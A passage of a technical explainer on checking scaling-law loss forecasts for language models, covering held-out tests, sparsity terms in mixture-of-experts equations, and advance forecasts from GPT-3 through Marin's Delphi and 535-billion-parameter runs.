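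Gadre and colleagues also tried many other fit sets. They sorted 29 RedPajama models by compute, drew random samples from the lowest part of the list and used each sample to predict the loss of the 900-billion-token run. The error tended to fall as they extended the sampling range to models with more compute. Their standard five runs did well compared with other sets that used similar compute, so a developer who picks five small runs less carefully should expect an error larger than 0.7%.

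### Five targets in particle physics

*Predict before you train* tested the standard equation with more fitted runs and more targets. Its models sort jets (sprays of particles from a collision) into 210 classes. The loss measures how badly they predict the correct class.

The researchers trained models at ten compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. For each combination of budget and model size, they tried three learning rates and up to three seeds, then kept the lowest loss. This gave 136 losses for the fit. Afterward they trained five larger models.

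| Parameters | Compute relative to the largest fitted budget | Measured loss | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5 times | 0.7859 | 0.7807 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 times | 0.7706 | 0.7732 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 times | 0.7675 | 0.7678 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37 times | 0.7634 | 0.7633 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 times | 0.7583 | 0.7567 | −0.22% |

The average error is 0.26%, and it does not grow with distance from the fitted runs. The forecasts stayed accurate even though the training recipe changed. The large runs used batches 32 times as big and made about 2.8 passes through the data, while no fitted run completed one pass.

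A small percentage error is easy to achieve here because the five measured losses hardly vary. Guessing their average for every model would give an average error of only 0.94%. The forecasts have a smaller error, even though they were made without knowing the average. The loss improves by a total of 0.028 nats across the five models. The average forecast error is 7% of that improvement, and the largest is 19%.

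The factor of 113 also overstates how far the forecasts extrapolate. All five large models were trained on 3 billion jets and the fitted runs on up to 1 billion, so the extrapolation in data was only about threefold. With the published coefficients, the data penalty makes up about 97% of the forecast for the largest model, so most of each forecast depended on the same threefold extrapolation. The test is a weaker check on the fitted floor, which could be anywhere from zero to about 0.2 with almost no change in the quality of the fit.

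From the second model to the fifth, the errors drift from +0.34% to −0.22%. Since these models were trained on the same amount of data, the fit overstates the benefit of a larger model over that range by about a third. The drift may be noise, as there is only one run of each size, but if it continued, the forecast for a still larger model would be further below the measured loss. The researchers gave no ranges for the five forecasts, so nobody can check how often such ranges would contain the measured loss, and they note that they tried only one cut-off. With 136 fitted losses at ten budgets, they could have repeated the test at several lower cut-offs without training anything new.

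### How a test can make a fit look too good

The most common problem is choosing the equation after seeing the held-out runs. Suppose five equations are equally poor, with independent random errors of standard deviation 1%. Any one of them would typically miss a given target by about 0.7%, but the best of the five would typically miss by less than 0.2%. Reporting only the best one makes it look four times as accurate as it is. The same applies to choosing a fitting objective, a cut-off for short runs or which outliers to drop. Lourie and colleagues avoided this by keeping their largest models for the final test. A developer with few runs can at least decide on the equation in advance and list every alternative they tried.

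A single target can be misleading even when the developer has chosen everything beforehand. A curve with the wrong slope often crosses the true one, and a run near the crossing will match the forecast almost perfectly. The particle physicists would have reported an error of 0.02% if they had trained only the 126-million-parameter model, and an error 33 times as large if they had trained only the 16-million-parameter model.

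Held-out runs close to the fitted range are also too easy a test. In the worked example, the straight line misses by about 0.02 nats at 4 times the compute, which might seem acceptable, but by 0.165 nats at 256 times. If most of the held-out runs are just above the cut-off, the average error will be low even when the fit is poor far beyond it, so the average should never replace the errors reported at each distance.

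Stating an error as a percentage of total loss also makes it look small. The straight line's first error, 0.018 nats, is 0.8% of the total loss but 4% of the reducible loss. A developer should therefore also give the error in nats and compare it with the benchmark's error.

Finally, researchers may leave out large runs that failed. Suppose the forecasts for eight held-out runs are off by 0.5% each, and two more runs end with losses 5% above the forecast after an unstable period in training. The average error is 0.5% without the failures and 1.4% with them. Leaving them out is reasonable if the question is whether the curve describes successful runs. But a developer about to train one very large model also needs to know how often such runs fail, so the table should list the failures and give the average error with and without them.

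The opposite problem can occur when the fit set contains only the best of several attempts but each large model gets one attempt, as in the particle-physics study. The fitted losses then benefit from tuning and lucky seeds that the large runs don't have, which tends to make the forecasts too low. Giving the held-out runs the same number of attempts would remove the difference, but often takes too much compute. Repeating the fit with a typical run from each combination instead of the best one takes less, and shows how much the selection changes the forecast.

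## Forecasting across sparsity levels

A forecast for a mixture-of-experts model can extrapolate in sparsity as well as size. Suppose a developer has trained models in which at least 10% of the experts are active for each token, and now plans one in which only 2% are. Even if the new model uses less compute than the largest fitted run, its sparsity is outside the range of the data. The ratio of active shares, here 10% to 2%, or a factor of 5, is a convenient measure of this distance because the usual equations contain powers of the active share.

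### Experts or parameters

Researchers define sparsity, S, in at least two ways. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of experts that are inactive, so a layer that has E experts and sends each token to K of them has S = (E − K)/E. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) uses the share of parameters that are inactive, S = 1 − N_a/N, where N_a of the N parameters are active. The 88% given earlier for Marin's mixture-of-experts run is also a share of parameters.

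The share of inactive parameters is lower than the share of inactive experts, because every token uses the attention layers and some other parts of the network. For example, suppose a model has 10 billion parameters, 9 billion of them in experts, and uses 2 of every 100 experts for each token, leaving 98% of its experts inactive. Its active parameters are the 1 billion outside the experts plus 2% of the 9 billion, or 1.18 billion, so about 88% of its parameters are inactive.

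Confusing the two can cause a large error in a forecast. Abnar and colleagues' fitted equation has two terms that depend on S, and for this model they add up to 1.06 nats at the correct value of 98%. Entering 88% instead would give 0.94 nats, making the forecast loss 0.12 nats too low.

The share of inactive parameters can also vary while the share of inactive experts stays fixed. In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) trained more than 670 models with 8 of 288 experts active, which fixed the share of inactive experts at about 97.2%. In their main grid, the ratio of total to active parameters ranged from 12 to 30, so 91.7 to 96.7% of the parameters were inactive. These runs therefore provide plenty of evidence about the effect of inactive parameters, but none about the effect of changing the share of inactive experts.

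The symbols also differ in meaning between papers. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses S for the proportion of active experts that are shared, meaning that they process every token, rather than for inactivity. It uses G for the number of active experts, while Sarkar and colleagues use G for how finely the experts are divided.

The usual compute estimate for these models, 6N_aD, can be too low at long context lengths. Abnar and colleagues found it close to a fuller count for models with a context length of 2,048 tokens. Wan and colleagues' models used 8,192 tokens, so attention took more compute per token. Total compute per token in their grid was 7 to 17 times N_a instead of 6 times, so two runs with the same N_a and D could differ in compute by a factor of 2.4.

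### An equation with sparsity terms

Abnar and colleagues trained models with 0, 25, 50, 75, 90, 95 and 98% of their experts inactive, using budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs. They added two terms to the standard equation:

L(N,D,S) = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/[(1 − S)^δ × N^γ] + e

N is the total number of parameters, and 1 − S is the share of experts that are active.

| Term | With the fitted coefficients | Role |
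|---|---|---|
| a/N^α | 16,612.5/N^0.5962 | Penalty for limited total parameters |
| b/D^β | 5,455.67/D^0.3954 | Penalty for limited training data |
| c/(1 − S)^λ | 0.4598 × (1 − S)^0.1666 | Effect of sparsity at any size |
| d/[(1 − S)^δ × N^γ] | 17.26/[(1 − S)^0.1603 × N^0.1595] | Penalty for limited active parameters |
| e | 0.94 | Constant |

The fitted λ is negative (−0.1666), so the third term shrinks as the model becomes sparser. The fourth term grows with sparsity if the total number of parameters is fixed. Its two exponents are almost equal, so it is close to 17.26/[(1 − S)N]^0.16, where (1 − S)N is roughly the number of active parameters. In effect, the equation has one loss term that depends on total parameters and another that depends on active parameters.

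The third term also makes the loss floor depend on sparsity. With unlimited parameters and data, the predicted loss is 1.40 nats for a dense model, 1.25 at 90% sparsity and 1.18 at 98%. The entropy of text cannot depend on the model, so these floors can't all be the entropy. The term probably describes a benefit of extra experts that would level off or change with scale if the fitted data covered a wider range.

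### Holding out the sparsest runs

To test the equation, Abnar and colleagues fitted it to every run except those at 98% sparsity, then used it to predict the loss of those runs. Their appendix gives the results below, except for the typical errors, which are the square roots of the mean squared errors.

| Measure | Fitted runs, up to 95% sparsity | Held-out runs, 98% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 99% | 68% |
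| Mean squared error | 0.00056 | 0.0058 |
| Typical error | 0.024 nats | 0.076 nats |
| Huber loss | 0.0036 | 0.0011 |

The typical error tripled in the extrapolation from 5% to 2% active experts, a factor of only 2.5. On Besiroglu and colleagues' curve at 10²⁰ FLOPs, an error of 0.076 nats is equivalent to a factor of about 1.8 in compute. Abnar and colleagues predicted loss much more accurately within the range of their data. They also fitted a smooth surface to the runs at a single compute budget, and its mean squared error on held-out runs was 0.0001.

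The fall in R² somewhat exaggerates the loss of accuracy, because the losses varied less in the held-out runs than in the fitted ones. R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the measured losses, so the same error gives a lower R² when the losses vary less. The published figures imply that the losses had a standard deviation of about 0.24 nats in the fitted runs and 0.13 in the held-out ones. If the losses had varied as much in the held-out runs as in the fitted ones, R² would have been about 90%, or between 84 and 95% allowing for rounding in the published 99%. If the error had not grown, the narrower spread would have lowered R² only to 97%. Most of the fall therefore reflects a real loss of accuracy, which the mean squared error measures better.

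The published Huber loss of 0.0036 for the fitted runs must be a total, because a run's Huber loss is never more than half its squared error, so the average could not exceed 0.00028. If the lower figure for the held-out runs is also a total, it may be lower only because there were fewer of them, rather than because the fit predicted them better.

### What the equation predicts as S approaches 1

The answer depends on what the developer keeps fixed. The table uses the published coefficients, 16.7 billion training tokens throughout, and the approximation that the active share of the parameters is 1 − S.

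| Sparsity | Total parameters, 1 billion active | Predicted loss | Active parameters, 10 billion in total | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 2.600 | 10 billion | 2.352 |
| 90% | 10 billion | 2.401 | 1 billion | 2.401 |
| 98% | 50 billion | 2.317 | 200 million | 2.514 |
| 99.9% | 1 trillion | 2.219 | 10 million | 2.926 |

If the developer adds inactive experts while keeping the active parameters fixed, the loss falls because the first and third terms shrink toward zero while the fourth hardly changes. The loss must eventually rise, because δ is slightly larger than γ, but with these coefficients that would happen only when fewer than one parameter in a trillion was active. If the developer fixes the total parameters instead, higher sparsity leaves fewer active parameters, and the loss grows without limit as S approaches 1.

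For a model with a trillion total parameters and a fixed amount of data, the equation predicts the lowest loss at about 92% sparsity, where the model uses only 8% of its parameters for each token. This implies that a dense model of the same size would have a loss about 0.05 nats higher, even though it would use 12 times the compute. Nothing in Abnar and colleagues' tests supports this. The result arises because the penalty for limited active parameters shrinks as models grow, while the third term's effect stays the same, so the third term eventually outweighs the penalty.

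At a fixed compute budget, sparsity also lets a model train on more tokens, because fewer of its parameters are active. Abnar and colleagues write in their list of findings that the best sparsity for a given model size rises with the budget, but they report in their appendix that it generally falls. The equation is consistent with the appendix. For a model with 10 billion total parameters, it gives a best sparsity of about 98% with 10²⁰ FLOPs and 94% with 10²¹. The larger budget already allows plenty of training data, so saving compute on each token helps less.

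### The forecast that routing would stop helping

Mixture-of-experts models are also called routed models, because a small network called a router sends each token to its experts. As Abnar and colleagues recount, Clark and colleagues (2022) found that routed models generally outperformed dense ones, but that the benefit diminished as the base model grew. If that trend continued, routing would eventually stop helping the largest models. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) challenged this conclusion. They attributed the shrinking benefit partly to the fact that Clark and colleagues' experiments trained all the models on the same number of tokens and kept the experts the same size relative to the rest of the network.

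A calculation shows how a fixed number of tokens can have this effect. Suppose routing always lowers the parameter penalty as much as making a dense model eight times larger. For this hypothetical case, the table uses Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients to compare training every model on 100 billion tokens with training each on 20 tokens per active parameter.

| Active parameters | Benefit of routing | Share of the dense model's reducible loss, 100 billion tokens | Share, 20 tokens per parameter |
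|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.184 nats | 33% | 26% |
| 10 billion | 0.083 nats | 23% | 26% |
| 100 billion | 0.037 nats | 14% | 27% |

When every model trains on 100 billion tokens, the data penalty stays at 0.197 nats. It makes up a growing share of the reducible loss as the models grow, and routing doesn't reduce it in this example. When the number of tokens grows with model size, routing removes about a quarter of the reducible loss at every size.

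By construction, the routed model is always as good as a dense model eight times its size, so routing never stops helping. But a developer who had only the 1- and 10-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens could easily predict a crossover. Routing lowers the logarithm of the loss by 0.081 for the smaller model and 0.039 for the larger one, and a straight line through these two points, plotted against the logarithm of model size, reaches zero at about 83 billion active parameters.

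The size of the experts matters for a different reason. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues introduced granularity, which measures how finely a layer is divided into experts. In the form that Zhao and colleagues reproduce, their equation is

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of active parameters and G is the granularity. Smaller experts raise G and lower the parameter penalty, so keeping the experts large gives up part of the benefit. After adjusting both granularity and training length, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues concluded that routed models can outperform dense ones at any compute budget.

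That conclusion is also an extrapolation, since no set of experiments covers every budget, but developers have since built very large routed models. Zhao and colleagues list one, Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The equation above has no term for the share of inactive experts, so it cannot forecast the effect of making a model sparser.

### Which sparsities the later laws tested

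Several scaling laws from 2025 and 2026 cover more of a routed model's design. For example, *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for how the model divides its compute between experts and attention. The table shows what each study observed. Predictions for models sparser than those studied are extrapolations based on the form of the equation.

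| Study | Inactive share in the observed runs | What the researchers held out |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 9 to 95% of parameters | Larger models and longer training, at similar sparsity |
| Li, Jiang and colleagues | 82.4, 90.9, 95.4 and 97.7% of experts | All runs at 97.7% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | About 50 to 98% of parameters | The models with the most active parameters |
| Wan and colleagues | 97.2% of experts, 92 to 97% of parameters | No other share of inactive experts |

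Zhao and colleagues made the most direct comparison of equations. They fitted each equation to the same 268 runs, which used models of up to 3.4 billion total parameters and up to 50 billion training tokens. They then predicted the losses of 88 other runs, which used models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens.

| Equation | Average error in loss |
|---|---|
| Standard equation, with total parameters and tokens | 0.0180 |
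| Also with active parameters | 0.0125 |
| Also with the number of active experts | 0.0083 |
| Also with the proportion of shared experts | 0.0059 |
| Two older mixture-of-experts equations | 0.0179 and 0.0152 |

Neither of the two older equations, Abnar and colleagues' and the one with granularity, did much better than the standard equation, which ignores sparsity. But Zhao and colleagues deliberately varied the number of active experts and the proportion of shared ones, and Abnar and colleagues' equation has no terms for those choices. The comparison shows that the details of a routed model's design affect its loss. It's weaker evidence about which equation would best predict a sparser model's loss, because the active share was at least about 5% in both the fitted and held-out runs.

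Zhao and colleagues nevertheless use their equation to recommend designs for much larger models. They calculate that a model with a trillion total parameters has the lowest loss when about 20% of them are active. Abnar and colleagues' equation gives 8%. Both figures are for a model more than 100 times larger than the largest in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, and a disagreement this large is a good reason not to rely on either.

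Zhao and colleagues saw the loss rise in small models when the active share was very high, but they raised that share by making the experts larger and fewer. In one series of models with 2.4 billion parameters, the number of routed experts (which the router chooses between) fell from 260 to 18. They attribute the higher loss to this distorted structure, so the result does not mean that using more parameters per token is itself harmful.

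Li, Jiang and colleagues are the only ones in this group who held out a whole sparsity level. All their models use 3 experts for each token, out of 17, 33, 65 or 129. They fitted the models with 17, 33 and 65 experts and predicted the losses of those with 129, where the active share is 2.3%, down from 4.6% with 65. The predicted and measured losses agree well in their plot, but they give no error figure to compare with Abnar and colleagues' 0.076 nats. When they fitted Abnar and colleagues' form to their own runs, it did reasonably well for large models but had substantial errors for small ones.

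As printed, their coefficients can't be used for forecasting. The constant term is 13.7 nats, but uniform guessing over their vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives a loss of only 11.8, so the printed equation always predicts a higher loss than guessing would give. A reader can find this error without access to the runs by comparing the constant term with the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size.

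### The same equation with opposite signs

Sarkar and colleagues refitted Abnar and colleagues' equation to their own runs, using the share of inactive parameters as S. They trained about 150 models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion total parameters. The coefficients changed substantially with expert size, so they first grouped the models by expert size and fitted each group separately. The typical error on the largest models by active parameters was between 0.0002 and 0.0037 nats. They then combined the groups in one equation with an extra factor for expert size, and the error on the largest 10% of models in each group was 0.0078 nats.

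These errors are about a tenth of Abnar and colleagues' or less, but Sarkar and colleagues chose their held-out runs by active size, so their result is evidence that the equation extrapolates to larger models. Only Abnar and colleagues' test measures extrapolation to sparser models.

The exponent λ is 0.125 in the combined equation and −0.167 in Abnar and colleagues' equation. Both fits predict that adding inactive experts lowers the loss over most of the range of the data, even though the signs of λ alone suggest that sparsity raises the loss in one study and lowers it in the other. The other coefficients offset the difference in λ. Sarkar and colleagues found that their data clearly determined only two exponents, those for training data and expert size.

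The difference matters when extrapolating beyond the data. The table gives the predicted change in loss for a model with 1 billion active parameters and a fixed amount of data, treating the active share of experts as equal to the active share of parameters. For Sarkar and colleagues' equation, each expert is a quarter as wide as the dense layer that the experts replace.

| Change in sparsity | Abnar and colleagues' equation | Sarkar and colleagues' equation |
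|---|---|---|
| From 90% to 98% | −0.084 nats | −0.052 nats |
| From 98% to 99.9% | −0.098 nats | +0.018 nats |

In Sarkar and colleagues' equation, the loss reaches its minimum at about 99.4% sparsity and then rises. Their sparsest runs were at about 98%, so no run shows whether the loss actually rises beyond that minimum. They explicitly don't claim that their measured trend continues close to 100% sparsity.

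Using such an equation to choose a design makes the problem worse. For a fixed compute budget, Sarkar and colleagues' predicted loss keeps falling up to 98.5% sparsity, the highest they consider. A developer who picks the lowest predicted loss will end up at the edge of the data, where the equation has the least support. The best sparsity in their calculations dropped to between about 91 and 96% once they counted the time a real cluster spends moving data between chips.

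A developer can often avoid extrapolating in sparsity, because a small model can have the same share of inactive experts as a large one and still need little compute. If the target will use 2% of its experts, the fit set should include several small models of different sizes that also use 2%. The sizes should vary because the effect of sparsity may change with scale, as it does in both fitted equations. The main practical limit is memory, since the hardware has to store the inactive experts too. At 98% sparsity, a model with 200 million active parameters could have as many as 10 billion in total.

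## Comparing advance forecasts with the runs that followed

An advance forecast is a predicted loss that a developer records before the large run finishes, and ideally before it starts, so that nobody can adjust the fit after seeing the result. Until 2026, developers published the best-known forecasts only after the run had succeeded, usually as a point on a graph. Marin, the team behind the Delphi models, has since announced predictions for several large runs before the results were known.

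### From GPT-3 to Llama 3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), four months after Kaplan and colleagues published their compute law. The paper reports that the power law continued for two more orders of magnitude in compute with only small deviations. It plots the line L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where L is the loss in nats and C is compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs each). GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73 nats on this line. Because GPT-3 trained on different text from Kaplan's models, a reader in January 2020 could have predicted roughly how fast the loss would fall, but not the loss itself.

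Kaplan and colleagues also calculated where their compute trend would have to break. Under their rule for splitting compute, C, the number of training tokens, D, grows only as C^0.27. The loss of a data-limited model falls as D^(−0.095), or about C^(−0.026) under this rule. The compute law falls faster, as C^(−0.050), so it eventually predicts a lower loss than the data would allow. They put the crossing at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats, and warned that the scale could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute, so it did not test the prediction. Later models did not really test it either, because after Hoffmann and colleagues revised the rule, developers trained on far more tokens, which removed most of the conflict between the two laws.

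OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of much smaller models. The report's graph shows GPT-4 almost exactly on the fitted curve, but OpenAI did not disclose how much compute the model used.

*DeepSeek LLM* (2024) contains a similar graph. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fitted a curve to runs at eight compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the losses of its models with 7 and 67 billion parameters were close to that curve. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used its scaling law for ordinary text to choose the model's size. But the forecast in the paper is for the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, which Meta then converted into a score.

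| Model | Extrapolation factor | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Direction of the error | Public before the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | About 100 | 1.73 nats, from the plotted line | On a graph | Not stated | The trend, but no number |
| GPT-4 | About 10,000 | On a graph | On a graph | Not stated | No |
| DeepSeek LLM, 67 billion parameters | About 2,700 by the 6ND estimate | On a graph | On a graph | Not stated | No |
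| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 3,800 | None for ordinary text | | Benchmark score slightly better than forecast | No |

A graph is weak evidence that a forecast was accurate. An error of 1% in total loss can matter as much as doubling the compute, but on an axis covering several nats it is smaller than the dot marking the run. None of the four reports includes a range for the forecast or the number of other forecasts the developer made.

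### The Delphi forecast

Marin registered its forecast for the largest Delphi model in advance. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, this dense model has 24.96 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens with about 10²³ FLOPs. Marin's model cards report that the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss, but they omit both losses and the direction of the error. For the fit, the cards cite the team's post *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*.

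The forecast relied on a recipe that turns any compute budget into a complete model configuration. One rule scales the learning rate in proportion to T^(−0.3), where T is the number of training tokens. Going from the recipe's reference length of 2.5 billion tokens to 628 billion cuts the learning rate to about a fifth, before any other adjustments. The optimizer, AdamH, keeps most weight matrices at their initial overall size, which removes the need to tune weight decay, a setting that normally shrinks the weights. Every run raises its learning rate over the first 10% of training and lowers it to zero over the last 20%. These rules made the large run much less likely to be tuned worse than the small ones or to end at a different point in its schedule.

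The recipe was also heavily tuned. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) describes a Delphi sweep of 3,737 runs that varied seven optimizer settings at 24 combinations of model width, batch size and training length. The scaling suite has 88 runs. The 81 in the fit set used budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The other seven were three runs at 10²¹ FLOPs with different seeds, three at 10²², and one at 10²³, or about 3, 33 and 333 times the largest budget in the fit set.

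Marin says that the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run it predicted, but that figure counts only the largest fitted run. If just five of the 81 fitted runs used the top budget, those five alone took 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or a 67th of the target's compute, and the tuning sweep added more. The forecast still used much less compute than the target run, but the reduction was well below 300-fold.

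The 0.2% error looks partly lucky when compared with the errors at the intermediate targets. Li and Liu report that the team's forecast missed the seven larger runs by an average of 0.0182 nats on Paloma, a collection of test texts from many sources. For any loss between 2 and 3 nats, 0.2% is at most 0.006 nats. If both figures refer to the same forecast and test text, the forecast must have missed the other six runs by about 0.02 nats on average. It would then have been several times more accurate at 333 times the fitted compute than at 3 and 33 times, although errors normally grow with distance. A typical error of 0.02 nats is a fairer guide to the method's accuracy. On Besiroglu and colleagues' curve at 10²² FLOPs, that error is equivalent to a factor of about 1.4 in compute, which is still good.

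Li and Liu also tried other methods on the same 81 runs after the results were known. The standard equation missed the seven larger runs by 0.149 nats on average, eight times the error of Marin's forecast, so a good set of runs did not guarantee a good forecast. This fits with Mlodozeniec and Frei's finding that curves which match the Delphi runs about equally well can differ greatly at 300 times the compute.

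Their own method uses TabPFN, a neural network that predicts missing values in tables of numbers, to correct a fitted scaling law. Its average error over the seven runs was 0.0093 nats, about half that of Marin's forecast. But six of those runs are repeats at the two smaller compute budgets, where TabPFN did best. At 10²³ FLOPs its error was 0.032 nats, at least five times Marin's. If the three budgets are weighted equally, the average error is about 0.014 nats for TabPFN and 0.015 for Marin.

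### Marin's mixture-of-experts runs

Marin's next registered forecast was for the mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. At launch, the team predicted a final loss of 2.252, and about a month later Liang announced that the run had achieved a lower loss. Hall (2026) says in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the result was within 1% of the prediction. These statements imply a final loss between 2.230 and 2.252, so the forecast was too high by at most 0.0225 nats.

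A smaller, 67-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model called Snowball followed. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that both runs finished within 1% of their loss targets and had no loss spikes. The table compares them with Delphi and with Marin's largest run.

| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (FLOPs) | Result against forecast |
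|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 25 billion (all) | 628 billion | 25 | 1.0 × 10²³ | Within 0.2% |
| 129-billion-parameter model | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 63 | 1.0 × 10²³ | Loss lower by up to 1% |
| Snowball | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 5,000 | 1.2 × 10²³ | Within 1% |
| 535-billion-parameter model | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 780 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Average gap of 0.058 nats early in training |

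The first three runs used about the same compute, but their ratios of tokens to active parameters differ by a factor of 200. Errors of 1% or less over that range suggest that the method does not depend on a particular balance of size and data. However, these are only three results from one team. If Marin's forecasts had a standard error of 2%, all three would come within 1% about 6% of the time. A standard error of 1% is compatible with these results.

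Marin started training the 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026. By 2 September its parent organisation had published a prediction of the final Paloma result (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). The official forecast uses the equation L = 1.5 + A × C^(−α), which Marin fitted to four smaller runs. Marin fitted it separately at each fraction of training, so it predicts the loss throughout the run, including its final value.

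Fixing the floor at 1.5 leaves only two coefficients to estimate from four runs, which makes the forecast much less sensitive to noise, but 1.5 may be wrong. In the earlier four-run example, where the true floor is 1.817, fixing it at 1.5 would lower the forecast at 256 times the largest run's compute from 2.014 to 1.92 nats. The residuals on the four small runs would be at most about 0.5% of the loss.

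Li and Liu checked the official forecast against 14 evaluations made between 3.84% and 14.61% of the way through training and found an average error of 0.058 nats. Their own forecast, made with TabPFN and frozen on 25 August, had an average error of 0.022 nats, but it also used five early measurements from the run itself. Without those measurements, TabPFN's error was 0.079 nats, worse than the official forecast. The early measurements therefore explain the improvement, and a fair comparison would have given them to both methods.

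Neither figure is much evidence about the end of the run. The 14 evaluations come from a single loss curve, so they are closer to one test than to 14. The last was 2.2525 nats, which is almost the number registered for the 129-billion-parameter model, but only by coincidence. Li and Liu's forecast for the completed run was 2.031 nats, with a 90% range of 1.850 to 2.455. That range is too wide to be of much use, because its top is well above the loss the model had already reached with 85% of its training left.

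Dial reports that the run finished on 5 November, about four weeks early, after the planned 18 trillion tokens. During training, the team updated the data mixture, later moved to a second phase of it, and extended the context length from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Comparing the final loss with the forecast requires knowing which of these changes the forecast allowed for.

### Judging a miss

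When a large run misses its forecast, the cause may be noise between seeds, a change in the recipe or data, or a bad fit. A developer can usually tell these apart with a few extra small runs.

Suppose a developer forecast a loss of 2.100 nats with a standard error of 0.02, and the run ended at 2.060. Repeat runs at a small size differ by about 0.003 nats. The forecast missed by 0.04 nats, about 13 times as much, so the random seed is very unlikely to explain the miss unless noise grows a great deal with scale. Suppose also that the large run had more computer code in its training data than the small ones. The developer can retrain two of the small models with the new mixture. If their losses fall by 0.028 and 0.030 nats, the change in data probably explains about 0.03 of the 0.04 nats. The remaining 0.01 is half the forecast's standard error, so an error of that size is unsurprising.

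If the two small models had shown no change, the fit would be the most likely cause of the error. Runs of intermediate size help narrow down the cause. Errors that grow steadily from 3 to 33 to 333 times the fitted compute suggest a wrong exponent or floor, while an error that appears only in the largest run suggests something specific to that run. Running several seeds at each intermediate size, as in Delphi, makes the pattern clearer. If the results from all three seeds miss the forecast in the same direction, and by much more than they differ from one another, the curve is wrong at that size, whatever the cause.

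Some faults appear only in long runs and would be easy to mistake for a bad fit. While preparing the 535-billion-parameter run, Dial's team found that the software miscalculated the size of the weights in the last layer. In about one run in ten, this error made the layer collapse roughly once every 10,000 steps. A small run of a few thousand steps would rarely show the fault, but the large run had about 390,000. The team also found that leaving out a penalty on the model's outputs made the loss diverge when the model trained on far more tokens than usual for its size. In both cases, a scaling law fitted to short, healthy runs would have badly under-predicted the loss even with correct coefficients.

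A lower loss than forecast is harder to interpret, because it looks like good news. The 129-billion-parameter model beat its forecast by at most 0.0225 nats. Assuming Besiroglu and colleagues' exponent, that gap is equivalent to a factor of 1.2 in compute with a loss floor of 1.5, or 1.3 with a floor of 1.8. Hall credits the same run with a theoretical 6.7-fold speedup over the dense Delphi recipe, but that figure compares the new recipe with the old one, not the run with its forecast. If the small runs behind the forecast already used the new recipe, the forecast of 2.252 already includes the recipe's advantage, and a lower loss mainly shows that the forecast was slightly too high.

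A poor fit can easily produce such a result, for example when the largest runs in the fit were badly tuned, which raises the forecast. Evidence for a better recipe would come from running the old and new recipes at the same compute, preferably at more than one size.

The loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Code is easier to predict than ordinary prose, and Snowball's training data contained more code than the 129-billion-parameter model's. Dial warns that this lowers Snowball's training loss, so the two losses are not directly comparable. A developer who adds code during a run may see the training loss drop below the forecast without any improvement in the model.

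### Selective publication

The reports on GPT-3, GPT-4, DeepSeek LLM and Llama 3 all describe successful forecasts, but a developer whose forecast had failed would have had little reason to include it. Suppose ten developers each make one forecast with a standard error of 1%. On average, one or two of them will come within 0.2% of the actual loss by luck. If only those publish, readers will conclude that scaling laws are five times as accurate as they are. The forecast by Clark and colleagues that routing would stop helping large models is a rare well-known failure, and it concerned a general trend rather than one run.

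Marin's team posts a forecast and then shows the loss live during training, so a bad miss would be public even if nobody wrote about it. The five forecasts in *Predict before you train* were not announced in the same way, but the paper gives the predicted and measured loss for every target, including the worst, which is more than most developers have published.

Registration can also affect which models a team builds. Dial writes that a registered forecast means something only if the team launches an architecture it trusts to scale predictably. For the 535-billion-parameter model, any large departure from the two earlier designs needed a bigger advantage to justify it, because the team would have lost the evidence of stability that those designs provided. This is sensible, but it means that Marin's record shows only how well a careful team can forecast a familiar kind of model. Forecasts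 will probably be worse for a new architecture, or for a run the developer has to rescue halfway through.

Choosing among several versions of a forecast has the same effect as choosing among several runs. Li and Liu revised their forecast for the 535-billion-parameter model more than once, but scored only the first version. They acknowledge setting the scoring rules after the first two results arrived. They used the average error over 14 evaluations, which probably left little room to choose a rule that favored their forecast, but setting the rules beforehand would have removed the doubt.

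### What to fix in advance

A single predicted number leaves too many ways to explain away a miss. A useful registration also settles the following:

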